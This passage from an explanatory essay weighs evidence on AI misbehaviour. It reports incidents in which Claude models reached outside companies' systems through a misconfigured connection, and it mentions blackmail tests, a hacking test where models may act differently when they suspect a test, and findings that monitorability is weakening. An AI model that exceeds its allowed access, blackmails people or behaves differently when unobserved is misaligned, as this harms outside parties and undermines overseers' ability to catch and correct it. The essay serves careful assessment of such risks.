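Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also supports a much smaller figure of roughly one incident per 120 million transcripts. After four incidents in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. But most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no chance to get into outside systems. In all four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration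 mistake had connected it to the internet. The figure also depends on how thorough the search was, since an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent commentary, tentatively accepts Anthropic's judgment that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 remains low. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the 96% figure, finds that several properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

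### Facts that would change a careful reader's mind

| | Blackmail tests | Incidents from X | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Whether models blackmail when an honest option might work | What the user asked for and which tools the system had | Whether it happens with the public product's safeguards on |
| Denominator | How often real agents face both a threat and a secret | How many conversations and agent tasks took place | How many runs gave the model an opportunity to go too far |
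| Comparison | The rate under a ban on blackmail, with no assigned goal | How often the same systems make false statements that serve no purpose | The rate when the model doesn't suspect a test |
| Repetition | Results for current models in scenarios by other teams | The same request in new conversations | Results from other testers with new scenarios |

Nearly all of these are facts about outcomes, and someone could use them without knowing what a token is. The main exception is which tools a system had, a fact about how a company built it. That fact alone would largely explain Grok's imaginary review queue.

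Knowing how models work is more useful for thinking of the questions. Only a reader who knows that fine-tuning changes behavior through examples and rewards is likely to ask whether Anthropic trained its newer models on scenarios like the hacking test. If it did, their better behavior on that test is weaker evidence of how they would behave in other situations, and a few dozen unfamiliar scenarios would be more informative than a thousand repetitions of the old ones.
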